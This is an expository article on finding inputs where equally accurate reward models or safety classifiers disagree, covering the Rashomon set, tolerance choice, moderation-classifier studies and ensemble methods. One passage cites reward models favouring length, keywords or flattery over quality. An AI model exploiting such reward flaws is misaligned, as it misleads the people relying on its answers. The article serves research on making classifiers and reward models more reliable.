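# Detecting ambiguity in reward models and safety classifiers

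## Ambiguity in reward models and safety classifiers

Reward models and safety classifiers stand in for human judgement of text. A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt, and a safety classifier predicts whether a text breaks a safety policy. Developers fit both to a limited set of human labels. Different models often fit those labels about equally well but give different answers on new inputs. An input is ambiguous if such models differ on it, and detecting ambiguity means finding these inputs before anyone relies on the answer.

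### What each kind of model learns from

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, assesses a user's prompt to a language model, the model's response, or a comment posted on a platform. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes this task as a bounded labelling decision, such as whether an input is harmful or whether the model complied with a request. Developers train the classifier on texts labelled by whether they violate the policy. The classifier computes a probability p(x) that a text x is a violation. Training lowers the average loss over the texts, where the loss is −log p(x) for texts labelled as violations and −log(1 − p(x)) for the rest.

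Safety labels depend on a policy, which can vary. *Shieldstral* (2026), a classifier with 3 billion parameters, treats moderation as a yes-or-no question and adapts to the operator's policy, because text that is suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could do harm on a mental-health platform. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "Controversial", for inputs whose safety may reasonably be judged differently depending on context or policy.

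A reward model learns from comparisons. Annotators see a prompt x and two responses, and pick the one they prefer, which gives a triple (x, y⁺, y⁻) with the preferred response first. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these choices to a score r:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. To train the model, developers choose parameters θ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss that *RewardUQ* (2026) writes as

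$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

If the model's rewards for a pair differ by 3, the loss is 0.05 when the order is right and 3.05 when it is wrong. A tie gives a loss of 0.69. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns that the inferred scores are underdetermined outside the data's coverage.

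The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the scores themselves are underdetermined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant C(x) to all the scores for a prompt x leaves the fit unchanged. This complicates taking the median score of several models, so they removed the ambiguity with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Two reward models that differ only by such a constant still rank every pair of responses to a prompt in the same order. When comparing reward models, we can therefore treat a model's answer as the order in which it ranks two responses to one prompt, and ignore the raw scores.

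### Competing models and ambiguous inputs

The hypothesis space is the set of all input-to-answer rules that a training method could produce. For a neural network of fixed design, each setting of the weights gives one rule, and training returns one of these rules. Competing models are members of this set that fit the same labels about equally well, within a chosen tolerance, but may still answer new inputs differently. An input is ambiguous if competing models give different answers to it. Examples are a text that one safety classifier flags and another passes, and a prompt with two responses that two reward models rank in opposite orders.

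Suppose the preferred response in every training comparison is both more accurate and longer. A model that scores accuracy and a model that scores length would then fit the data equally well, but they would rank a short correct answer and a long wrong one in opposite orders. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites work in which reward models favoured length, keywords or flattery regardless of quality, and attributes part of the problem to limited preference data that cannot separate the true reward function from incorrect alternatives.

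Whether an input counts as ambiguous depends on the hypothesis space. If the space contained every conceivable rule, every new input would be ambiguous, because any rule that fits the labels could be changed to give the opposite answer on that input alone and still fit equally well. No input would be ambiguous if the space contained only one rule. A claim that an input is or is not ambiguous is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which models were compared and how well they had to fit the labels.

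Label noise is a different defect from ambiguity. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) defines label noise as the discrepancy between a dataset's labels and an unobserved ground truth. Ambiguity would remain even if every label were correct, because it concerns new inputs for which the existing labels support more than one answer. Researchers therefore class ambiguity as uncertainty about the model and label noise as uncertainty about the label.

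### Four rules that fit the same comments

To illustrate these definitions, suppose a platform has 1,000 comments that moderators have labelled for whether they break a rule against abuse. Of these, 400 contain a certain insult word and also attack a person. The other 600 do neither. The moderators gave 50 of the comments (5%) the wrong label by mistake.

That rate is fairly low. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found label errors of 6% to 21% in existing datasets, though not in safety data specifically. Public safety benchmarks also have wrong labels, enough that *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an openly released safety classifier, gives a second set of scores using corrected labels.

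Four simple rules suggest themselves: flag the word, flag the attack, flag a comment that has either, flag only a comment that has both.

| Kind of comment | Among the 1,000 | In deployment | Word | Attack | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and attack | 400 | 90%, together with "neither" | flag | flag | flag | flag |
| Neither | 600 | (see above) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Word only | 0 | 6% | flag | pass | flag | pass |
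| Attack only | 0 | 4% | pass | flag | flag | pass |

All four rules flag the same 400 labelled comments and pass the same 600, so they disagree with the labels on the same 50 comments. Correcting those 50 labels would bring every rule down to zero errors, but the rules would still be tied.

The tied rules give different results in deployment. Some users write the word without attacking anybody, for instance when they report what a stranger shouted at them, and others attack people in clean language ("nobody would miss you"). The word rule and the attack rule disagree on both kinds of comment, which together make up 10% of all comments. If the platform meant to forbid attacks, the attack rule makes no errors, the rule that flags only attacks containing the word is wrong on 4% of comments, the rule that flags any comment with the word or an attack is wrong on 6%, and the word rule is wrong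 on 10%. On a site with a million comments a day, the word rule would flag 60,000 harmless comments and miss 40,000 attacks.

The usual safeguard against a bad model is held-out accuracy: set aside some labelled examples, train on the rest, and count the correct answers on the part set aside. Here it is useless, and a short argument shows why. Two models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where their answers differ. For any two classifiers h and h′ and any source of data D, therefore,

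$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(h) - \mathrm{acc}_D(h')| \le P_D\big(h(x) \ne h'(x)\big)$$

In the source that supplied the 1,000 comments, word and attack always occur together, so the right-hand side is zero for every pair of the four rules. All four score about 95% on held-out comments, and their scores would still be equal on a held-out set of ten million. The probability that matters is the one in deployment, where the word and attack rules disagree on 10% of comments. Labels from the original source provide no evidence about which of the two is right on those comments.

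Real data are rarely this tidy. If a sample of 1,000 comments contains no word-only comments, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that they make up less than about 0.3% of the source. If the sample contained five, the word and attack rules would differ in accuracy by at most half a percentage point, while variation in the number of flipped labels alone moves the score by about 0.7 points from one sample of 1,000 to the next. A team comparing two scores from separate samples would not reliably detect this difference, but it would learn a good deal by reading the labels on those five comments.

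Developers of working classifiers encounter both kinds of error. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes shortcut failures in which a classifier either refuses harmless text close to a policy's subject or misses harm in adversarial and conversational inputs. The word rule would produce roughly these errors on word-only and attack-only comments, respectively. HaloGuard's training data include paired counterfactuals (matched examples that differ in the feature that should decide the label) to break such shortcuts.

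Eisenstein and colleagues measured ambiguity in reward models directly. They trained 25 models for each task and model size, using five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed and five fine-tuning runs on top of each. On held-out comparisons for two tasks, summarising posts and helpful dialogue, the models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points. The researchers then generated 16 responses to each prompt with a language model and scored them with each reward model. Two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, in both tasks and at every size.

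That figure needs some care because choosing one response out of 16 is a much finer test than choosing between two, and some of the disagreements will have been inconsequential near-ties. Two models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time. The models were also small by present standards, at 3 billion parameters or fewer. Still, models with nearly equal accuracy behaved differently, and the shift that exposed the difference came from the ordinary use of a reward model, searching for high-scoring responses.

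Better benchmark scores would limit disagreement between reward models only on the benchmark itself. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the top models agree with annotators 94% of the time on RewardBench 1 and 84% on RewardBench 2, two public test sets for reward models. Two models that each score 94% can still disagree with each other on up to 12% of the test pairs, and two that score 84% can disagree on up to 32%.

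### Where the problem got its name

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein described the problem in 2014, in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI announced the agenda that December in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. Soares and Fallenstein asked how a machine more capable than people could learn human values from examples. They imagined a training set that labels observations of happy humans "good" and observations of needless suffering "bad". The simplest generalisation might be that people value human-shaped things with happy expressions, and a system that learned this might build animatronic dolls.

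A later edition of the agenda, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, keeps the statement under the heading "Ambiguity Identification". The aim is to find the dimensions that a training set neglects, so that the system can ask its operators about them. The agenda also touches on a difficulty that remains, which is that training sets neglect countless dimensions and people care about some (are the human-shaped things actually human?) far more than others (is there a breeze?). For example, the 1,000 comments do not settle whether the policy covers the word in capital letters, in a comment of 5,000 words, or on a public holiday. If a detector raised every such question, each would point to a real ambiguity, but its operators would soon stop reading them.

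The longer name, inductive ambiguity identification, comes from a second MIRI agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who credit the name to Soares and Fallenstein. MIRI announced the agenda in *New paper* in July 2016 and said that about half of its research team's time would go to it. Taylor and colleagues put the problem first among eight research topics. They ask how to train a system to detect, and tell its operators about, cases where the training data leave the classification of a new input highly underdetermined. They add that the system should query the user "only when necessary". The same year, a group led by Dario Amodei discussed what Taylor and colleagues consider the same technical challenge, under the name "robustness to distributional change".

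Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a parable from Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992). The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does so well on so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They find that the network has learned to measure brightness, because the photographs of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy one. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that would recognise that its training data shows no Soviet tanks under cloud and ask for clarification. In the comment example, brightness corresponds to the word, a Soviet tank to the attack, and the missing photograph to a comment that contains the attack without the word.

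There is no good evidence that the Army ever did this. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions also contradict one another. In some, the network distinguishes between two armies' tanks. In the older version in *Detecting Tanks*, it distinguishes woods with half-hidden tanks from the same woods without them, and the tank photos are sunny. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the tank photos are cloudy. Marvin Minsky blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The story most likely began with a comment by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email that appears in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he recalls standing up after a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, to suggest that a tank-detecting network had only learned to detect the weather. *The Neural Net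 Tank Urban Legend* argues that the researchers had built their dataset to avoid this flaw. The story illustrates the problem well but is not evidence of how often it happens.

Taylor also sketched how a detector might work in a 2016 talk, published by MIRI as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. Her example has eight points on a plane, four positive and four negative, and several boundaries that all separate them correctly. The detector checks which side of each boundary a new point falls on. If the boundaries classify the point differently, the detector returns "ambiguous", asks a human for the label, and discards the boundaries that the label contradicts. The formal version of this method, "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, has guarantees only for simple hypothesis spaces that contain the correct rule.

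Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that this fell well short of what they wanted. Most existing methods assumed either a very simple set of rules or new inputs from a distribution that the learner could already sample. Neither assumption holds if people react to the system, as the Soviets would by repainting their tanks to look American. Moderators face the same problem, because once users learn that a platform flags the insult word, they will insult people without using it, and the share of attack-only comments will rise above 4%.

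### The order of work

The first step is to produce competing models, because ordinary training yields only one and checking for disagreement requires at least two. The choice of models matters. Suppose the procedure found only the word rule and the rule that accepts either feature. The two would disagree on attack-only comments and agree on every word-only comment. If the platform cares about attacks, both would be wrong on the word-only comments, which make up 6% of the traffic, and a check for disagreement would not identify any of them as ambiguous.

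The next step is to find where the models disagree, which requires inputs from outside the labelled set but no new labels. Running the four rules on a day of unlabelled comments would reveal the 10% on which they differ. Real models will also disagree for other reasons. Sometimes one model has fit a flipped label, and sometimes careful moderators would disagree about the comment too, either because the policy is unclear or because their values differ. It is best to set these comments aside before asking people for labels, since labelling them takes as much work as labelling any others and does little to help choose between the rules.

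Two correct labels can then identify the right rule, which no number of labels from the original source could do. If moderators say that a word-only comment is acceptable, that eliminates the word rule and the "either" rule, and a verdict on one attack-only comment decides between the remaining two. With one label in twenty flipped, a prudent team would ask several moderators about each comment.

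The last task is to estimate how much ambiguity remains. Two answers are enough to choose among four rules about one word and one kind of attack. They don't resolve ambiguity about threats, sarcasm or comments in a language missing from the 1,000 comments. Models that nobody thought to train might still disagree on those cases.

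## Deciding which models fit the labels equally well

The four rules in the comment example make 50 errors each, but trained models seldom tie exactly. If one makes 50 errors on the held-out labels and another makes 56, someone has to decide whether the second still counts as a competing model. Every later step depends on this decision, because a search for ambiguous inputs can only find disagreement among the models it compares.

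### The near-optimal set

The usual approach is to set a tolerance, ε (epsilon), on the error rate. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from a baseline classifier h₀, normally the one that a developer would deploy. Its error rate R̂(h₀) is the share of labelled examples that it gets wrong. The near-optimal set contains every rule in the hypothesis space H whose error rate is at most ε higher:

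$$S_\varepsilon(h_0) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat R(h) \le \hat R(h_0) + \varepsilon\}$$

Marx and colleagues call this the ε-level set. Many others call it the "Rashomon set", because the statistician Leo Breiman compared competing models to the witnesses in the film *Rashomon*, who give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Some authors instead use a relative tolerance, admitting a model if its error is at most (1 + ε) times the baseline's. This can be much stricter than an absolute tolerance with the same ε. With a baseline error of 5% and ε = 0.01, a relative tolerance admits models with up to 5.05% error, while an absolute tolerance admits models with up to 6%.

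For neural networks, it is safer to measure error on held-out labels than on training labels, because a network can memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones. A network that memorised all 1,000 comments, with their 50 flipped labels, would have no training error, while the correct rule would have 5%. Any tolerance below the rate of label noise would then exclude the correct rule. Marx and colleagues use the training labels, which is reasonable for their small linear classifiers. On one dataset, the baseline had 32.7% error in training and 33.4% on new data.

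The plain error rate counts false alarms and misses equally. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models and dedicated guardrails on seven safety benchmarks. One model flagged 85% of the harmless content, and another missed 54% of the harmful content. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2023) defines the near-optimal set for any performance measure, so an operator who worries mainly about misses can set the tolerance on the miss rate.

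### Four measures of disagreement

Marx and colleagues measure disagreement within the set in two ways. Ambiguity, in their narrow sense, is the share of inputs on which at least one competing model contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competing model. The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average:

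$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S_\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S_\varepsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) use two measures that don't need a baseline. Arbitrariness is the share of inputs on which at least two competing models conflict. Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen competing models conflict on an input, averaged over all inputs. If the baseline is one of the competing models, arbitrariness equals ambiguity, because whenever two models conflict, the baseline must disagree with at least one of them.

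For the four comment rules, the measures come out as follows, whichever rule serves as the baseline.

| Measure | On the 1,000 labelled comments | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0% | 10% |
| Discrepancy | 0% | 10% |
| Arbitrariness | 0% | 10% |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0% | 6.7% |

On each word-only or attack-only comment, two rules flag and two pass, so four of the six pairs of rules disagree. These comments make up 10% of the traffic, so two rules disagree on an average of 6.7% of comments (four sixths of 10%). Ambiguity and discrepancy differ if we remove the attack rule and deploy the word rule. Ambiguity stays at 10%, because the "either" rule contradicts the word rule on attack-only comments and the "both" rule contradicts it on word-only comments. Discrepancy falls to 6%, because neither rule contradicts the word rule on both kinds of comment.

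Marx and colleagues define their measures on the training data, where they would miss this problem completely. Watson-Daniels and colleagues allow the measures to be computed on any sample. Once we know which models belong to the set, the measures don't require labels, so a platform can compute them on a day of ordinary traffic.

Accuracy on a dataset limits discrepancy on that dataset. Two classifiers that differ on a comment cannot both be right, so the number of comments they differ on is at most their total number of errors. If a baseline has error rate R̂(h₀) and a competing model's error rate is at most ε higher, they differ on at most 2R̂(h₀) + ε of the comments, or 11% with a 5% baseline error rate and a tolerance of one percentage point. This figure may not hold in deployment, where the error rate is unknown.

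Two classifiers can also give the same verdict but different probabilities. Watson-Daniels and colleagues count two risk estimates as conflicting if they differ by at least a threshold the user chooses. They show two models with nearly the same loss and the same yes-or-no predictions that estimate the risk in one case at 9.3% and 40%. With reward models, we can count pairs of responses that they rank in opposite orders, or apply a threshold to the difference between the models' Bradley–Terry probabilities. Probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95, for example, conflict at a threshold of 0.2 even though both models rank the same response higher.

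### Setting the tolerance

*Model Selection and Averaging* gives two grounds for choosing ε: how much extra error is acceptable in practice, and whether the models are statistically distinguishable. The second is better for finding ambiguity, because if a model clearly fits the labels worse than the baseline, its disagreement with the baseline is only weak evidence that the labels allow more than one answer.

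*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) sets ε statistically, as the smallest difference in error rate at which two models' 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals (exact confidence intervals) no longer overlap. Suppose the baseline makes 50 errors on 1,000 held-out comments. Its interval runs from about 3.7% to 6.5%. Another model's interval lies entirely above this range only when its error rate reaches about 8.2%, so ε is about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 labels and the same baseline error rate, ε would shrink to about 0.9 points.

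Label noise limits how small this tolerance can be. If all 1,000 labels were correct, the attack rule would make no errors, and the method could tell it apart from a model that made nine, so the tolerance would be 0.9 points. The moderators' 5% error rate more than triples the tolerance, because each model's score then includes errors that come from the labels rather than the model. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* makes the same point more generally, that a difference must be larger to be meaningful when the baseline's error is higher.

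Testing both models on the same comments allows a finer comparison. McNemar's test ignores every comment that both models get right or both get wrong. If one model alone is right on b comments and the other alone on c, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 separates the models at 95% confidence. Suppose two models differ on 20 of the 1,000 comments, and the labels favour the first on 13 and the second on 7. The statistic is 36/20 = 1.8, so the labels cannot tell the models apart, even though the first makes six fewer errors. A split of 15 to 5 would give 5.0 and separate them, at a difference of one percentage point.

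Label noise affects this test less, since a flipped label matters only where the models differ. If the first model were right on all 20 comments and moderators mislabeled 5% of them, the labels would favor it by about 19 to 1. A result of 13 to 7 would require seven wrong labels. That could happen if moderators make most of their mistakes on comments that are also hard for models to classify.

### A tolerance too tight or too loose

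A tolerance that is too tight can exclude the correct rule by chance. Suppose a second sample of 1,000 comments includes five word-only comments, three of which moderators wrongly labelled as violations. The attack rule passes all five and disagrees with three labels, while the word rule flags all five and disagrees with two. With ε = 0, that difference of one label excludes the attack rule, and the "both" rule with it. The remaining rules, the word rule and the "either" rule, both flag word-only comments, so comparing them cannot reveal that those comments are ambiguous.

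A tolerance that is too small is easy to overlook, because the models in the resulting set are nearly identical and so rarely disagree. We can check for this by repeatedly resampling the held-out comments with replacement and forming the set again each time. If models keep entering and leaving the set, the tolerance is smaller than the labels can support.

A loose tolerance admits models that the labels contradict. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 comments are attacks in capital letters, and a model behaves like the attack rule except that it allows all 30. With the usual 5% of labels flipped, moderators have marked about 28 of them as violations. The model makes about 76 errors in total, and its confidence interval still overlaps the baseline's, so the interval method admits it. McNemar's test gives (28 − 2)²/30 = 22.5 and easily rejects it. The tolerance may be too loose if the admitted models disagree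 about inputs that closely resemble many labelled examples whose labels mostly agree.

A loose tolerance also makes the set of models very large. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) puts the size of the set for N cases at B^N, where B rises from 1 at zero tolerance towards 2. With 1,000 cases, a B of only 1.1 gives more than 10⁴¹ models. The paper also warns that a model found by random sampling may perform as badly as the tolerance allows. It still advises companies to choose the highest tolerance they can accept, because they want as many candidates as possible when searching for a less discriminatory model, but this reason doesn't apply to detecting ambiguity.

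*Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) checks the choice of ε by training on half of the labels and using the other half to measure the average accuracy of all the models in the set as ε grows. In its example, average accuracy rose until ε = 0.016 and then fell. It recommends a threshold slightly above the one that the initial data suggest. This is the safer choice because including an unnecessary model wastes some questions to moderators, whereas excluding the correct rule can hide a whole class of errors. Reporting disagreement at several tolerances, as Marx and colleagues do, also helps readers see how much the result depends on the choice.

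### Conflicting decisions in content moderation

In 2024, Gomez and colleagues applied their measures to toxic-text classifiers. They tested eight models with more than 3,000 downloads each on Hugging Face, a public repository, and used the most accurate as their reference. This model, a version of RoBERTa (a 2019 language model) with about 355 million parameters, had been fine-tuned on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit hate speech. They repeated the fine-tuning 40 times on 4,601 ToxiGen examples, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

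To choose the tolerance, they used a method based on Clopper–Pearson intervals at 95% confidence. This gave a relative ε of 0.016, and they kept 35 of the 40 models. By their definition, that admits a training error of up to 4.06% against the reference's 4.00%. They also fine-tuned a smaller RoBERTa model 20 times on 100,000 comments from the Jigsaw toxicity datasets and kept 16 of those models, with ε = 0.002. The results on four test sets were:

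| Test set | ToxiGen models: arbitrariness | ToxiGen models: pairwise disagreement | Jigsaw models: arbitrariness | Jigsaw models: pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 34.4% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateXplain | 31.9% | 8.4% | 26.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

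About a third of the texts received conflicting decisions from the ToxiGen models, but the typical split on those texts was closer to 5 models against 30 than to an even split. Gomez and colleagues therefore overstate the disagreement when they compare it to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. Flipping a fair coin on 34% of the texts would produce pairwise disagreement of about 17%, twice the measured figure. Adding models can raise arbitrariness but never lower it, so part of the difference between the two groups may come from comparing 35 models with 16.

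The choice of tolerance made little difference. When Gomez and colleagues included all 40 ToxiGen models, arbitrariness on DynaHate rose from 34.1% to 35.1%. The largest change was for the Jigsaw models on HateXplain, from 26.6% to 31.6%.

The choice of test data mattered much more. These datasets are difficult by design, and the reference model scored 58% on DynaHate and 64% on Social Bias Frames. All 20 Jigsaw models together conflicted on 4.7% of Wikipedia comments from a source in their own training data. The overall figure of 34% therefore applies to hard texts, many of them unlike the training examples, and should not be used as an estimate for a platform's everyday traffic.

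Some groups were affected more than others. Both sets of models gave conflicting decisions more often on anti-LGBTQ texts than on misogynist or misandrist ones. The rates were 35% and about 30% for the ToxiGen models, and the gap was wider for the Jigsaw models. On racist texts, the Jigsaw models' rate was more than twice their rate on misogynist or misandrist texts. (Elsewhere the paper gives 38% against 20% for racist and misogynist or misandrist texts, a ratio slightly below two.)

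Gomez and colleagues then compared the models with human annotators, using two datasets with several labels per text. The models disagreed more on texts that had divided the annotators, but they also disagreed on texts that all the annotators had labeled the same way. Human disagreement therefore accounts for only part of the disagreement between models.

More recent measurements on guardrails mostly compare different products, which differ in training labels and policies as well as seeds. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) applied three guardrails to the same language-model responses. LlamaGuard flagged 14% of them, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. The guardrails agreed less on individual responses than these totals suggest. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.66 for LlamaGuard and WildGuard and below 0.5 for the other two pairs. Given how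 often each guardrail flags, these values imply that each pair disagreed on roughly 10% to 16% of responses.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compared WildGuard and Llama-Guard-3 on a simpler question, whether a model had refused a harmful request, and found that they agreed on 186 of 200 responses. Each guardrail labeled seven responses as refusals that the other did not, so their refusal totals were equal even though they disagreed on 7% of the responses. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found a more systematic difference under the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. In that study, llama-guard passed many insults and nude images that were flagged by llama4, a general-purpose model from the same family.

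None of these comparisons isolates the differences between models that fit the same labels equally well, so they cannot be used to update the 2024 figures. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) isolates the effect of the seed and reports significant variation in individual predictions from fine-tuned language models, but it uses general language benchmarks rather than safety data.

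### Many models with similar answers

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that a person will reoffend. They used data on more than 17,500 releases to build 78 simple scoring models with errors within one percentage point of the best solutions they had found. The models gave very different weights to the same facts about a person, but two models picked at random agreed on 91% of the people in the test set, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

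These figures are almost the same as those for the ToxiGen models. Pairwise disagreement was 9%, compared with 8.3% for ToxiGen, and about 30% of people received conflicting predictions, compared with 34% of texts. To judge their results, Gomez and colleagues asked whether a random seed should ever decide if someone may speak, while Singh and Castillo compared the disagreement with the maximum possible given the models' error rates.

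That maximum follows from a short count. If r out of K models get an input wrong, r(K − r) pairs of models conflict on it. For a given average error L, the total is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the inputs. With μ = KL and f the fractional part of μ, pairwise disagreement is therefore at most

$$\frac{\mu(K-\mu) - f(1-f)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

or roughly 2L(1 − L) when there are many models. The four comment rules have an average error of 5% in deployment, which allows 10% disagreement. They reach only 6.7% because some of their errors coincide. If the recidivism models' error was close to the 35% of the models that Singh and Castillo started from, the maximum would be about 46%, far above the observed 9%. The ToxiGen models, with an average error of 15% on their own test set, could have disagreed on 26% of pairs and actually disagreed on 6.8%. By this standard, the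 moderation models also agreed far more than they had to.

So a large and varied set of competing models can still disagree very little. In the recidivism study, though, Singh and Castillo required that more adverse facts never lower a person's score and kept only models with similar error rates across groups. These restrictions may have removed some of the models that would have disagreed. They also did not search for the model most likely to change a particular person's prediction.

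Marx and colleagues show how much such a search can add. They used a public dataset on rearrests in the United States, from an investigation of the COMPAS risk tool. A pool of 1,100 logistic regressions, fitted with different penalties, gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. They then searched all linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best, partly by refitting the model with one person's prediction forced to change. This search gave an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%, so the pool had missed most of the conflicts.

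## Retraining on the same labels to see where models differ

Marx and colleagues could search all linear classifiers close to the best one, but such a search is not feasible for a neural network with billions of weights. Instead, researchers usually train the same kind of model several times on the same labels, changing something that should not matter, such as the random seed. They call the resulting models an ensemble.

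### The basic procedure

1. Train K models on the same labels, changing one thing between runs.
2. Score each model on held-out labels and discard any that fall outside the tolerance.
3. Run the rest on a large sample of new inputs, which need no labels.
4. For each input, count the pairs of models that conflict, which is v(K − v) if v of the K classifiers flag a text. For reward models, v is the number that rank the first of two responses higher.
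5. Sort the inputs by this count and start reading at the top.

With five classifiers, a 3–2 split gives six conflicting pairs out of ten, and a 4–1 split gives four.

If two models within the tolerance give different answers, the input is ambiguous by definition. If they agree, the input may still be ambiguous, because another model that fits the labels equally well may disagree. In the experiment by Gomez and colleagues, the typical split on a contested text was about 5 models to 30. If one training run in seven gives the minority answer, five models will all agree 46% of the time, and 20 models about 5% of the time. If only one run in a thousand does, even 20 models will all agree 98% of the time.

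### What to vary, and what it costs

| What varies | Training needed for K models | Cost of scoring an input | What the models share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | K pretraining runs, K fine-tuning runs | K passes | Labels and network design |
| Fine-tuning seed | K fine-tuning runs | K passes | Labels, design and pretrained weights |
| Resampled labels | K fine-tuning runs | K passes | Pretrained weights and most labels |
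| Low-rank adapters | K runs that each train few weights | K passes | Labels and pretrained weights |
| Small heads on a frozen model | One pass over the data, K small networks | About one pass | Labels and all the model's features |
| Dropout before the final layer | One fine-tuning run | One pass, then K through the final layer | One set of trained weights |
| Laplace approximation on a linear head | One linear fit and one matrix inverse | One pass | All the model's features and one best fit |

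Varying the fine-tuning seed changes a model much less than varying the pretraining seed, because every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights. But few teams can afford to repeat pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of unlabelled text. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, five seeds at each of three sizes, so that others can build ensembles from them without paying for pretraining.

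Resampling, or bootstrapping, means drawing n examples with replacement from the n available, so each run misses about 37% of them. This shows where an answer depends on a few labels. In the sample of 1,000 comments where moderators labelled five word-only comments and got three wrong, copies of the two correct labels would outnumber those of the three wrong ones in about one resample in four. A model trained on such a resample would tend to pass word-only comments. Resampling would not help with the original 1,000 comments, because the word and the attack always occur together there and so occur together in every resample.

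Training several small networks, called heads, on top of one language model takes much less compute than retraining the whole model several times. The language model turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers from which the final layers compute an answer. A team can freeze the model, compute each embedding once, and train all the heads on the results. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, each head has about half a million weights, compared with billions in the model underneath. However, no head can distinguish two kinds of comment if the embedding does not.

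Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the layers themselves while training relatively few weights. It keeps each weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. With a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, as in *RewardUQ*, the adapter has 0.8% as many weights as the matrix. Each adapter still needs its own pass through the whole model, both in training and in use.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units. If it stays on after training, each random mask gives a slightly different answer, and the spread of these answers can be used in place of an ensemble's. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, cite evidence that dropout represents the range of plausible models poorly. They instead track a Gaussian distribution over a few directions in which the weights can move, update it after each comparison,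 and sample models from it as needed. Their method ran much faster than the alternatives they tested, but the tests used simulated control tasks, not language.

The Laplace approximation also starts from a single trained model. It estimates how far the weights could move before the fit suffered, and describes that range with a Gaussian distribution. For a linear head that multiplies an embedding z by a set of weights, *RewardUQ* computes the uncertainty u as

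$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons and λ controls how strongly training pulls the weights towards zero. The uncertainty is large for embeddings that point in a direction the comparisons never tested.

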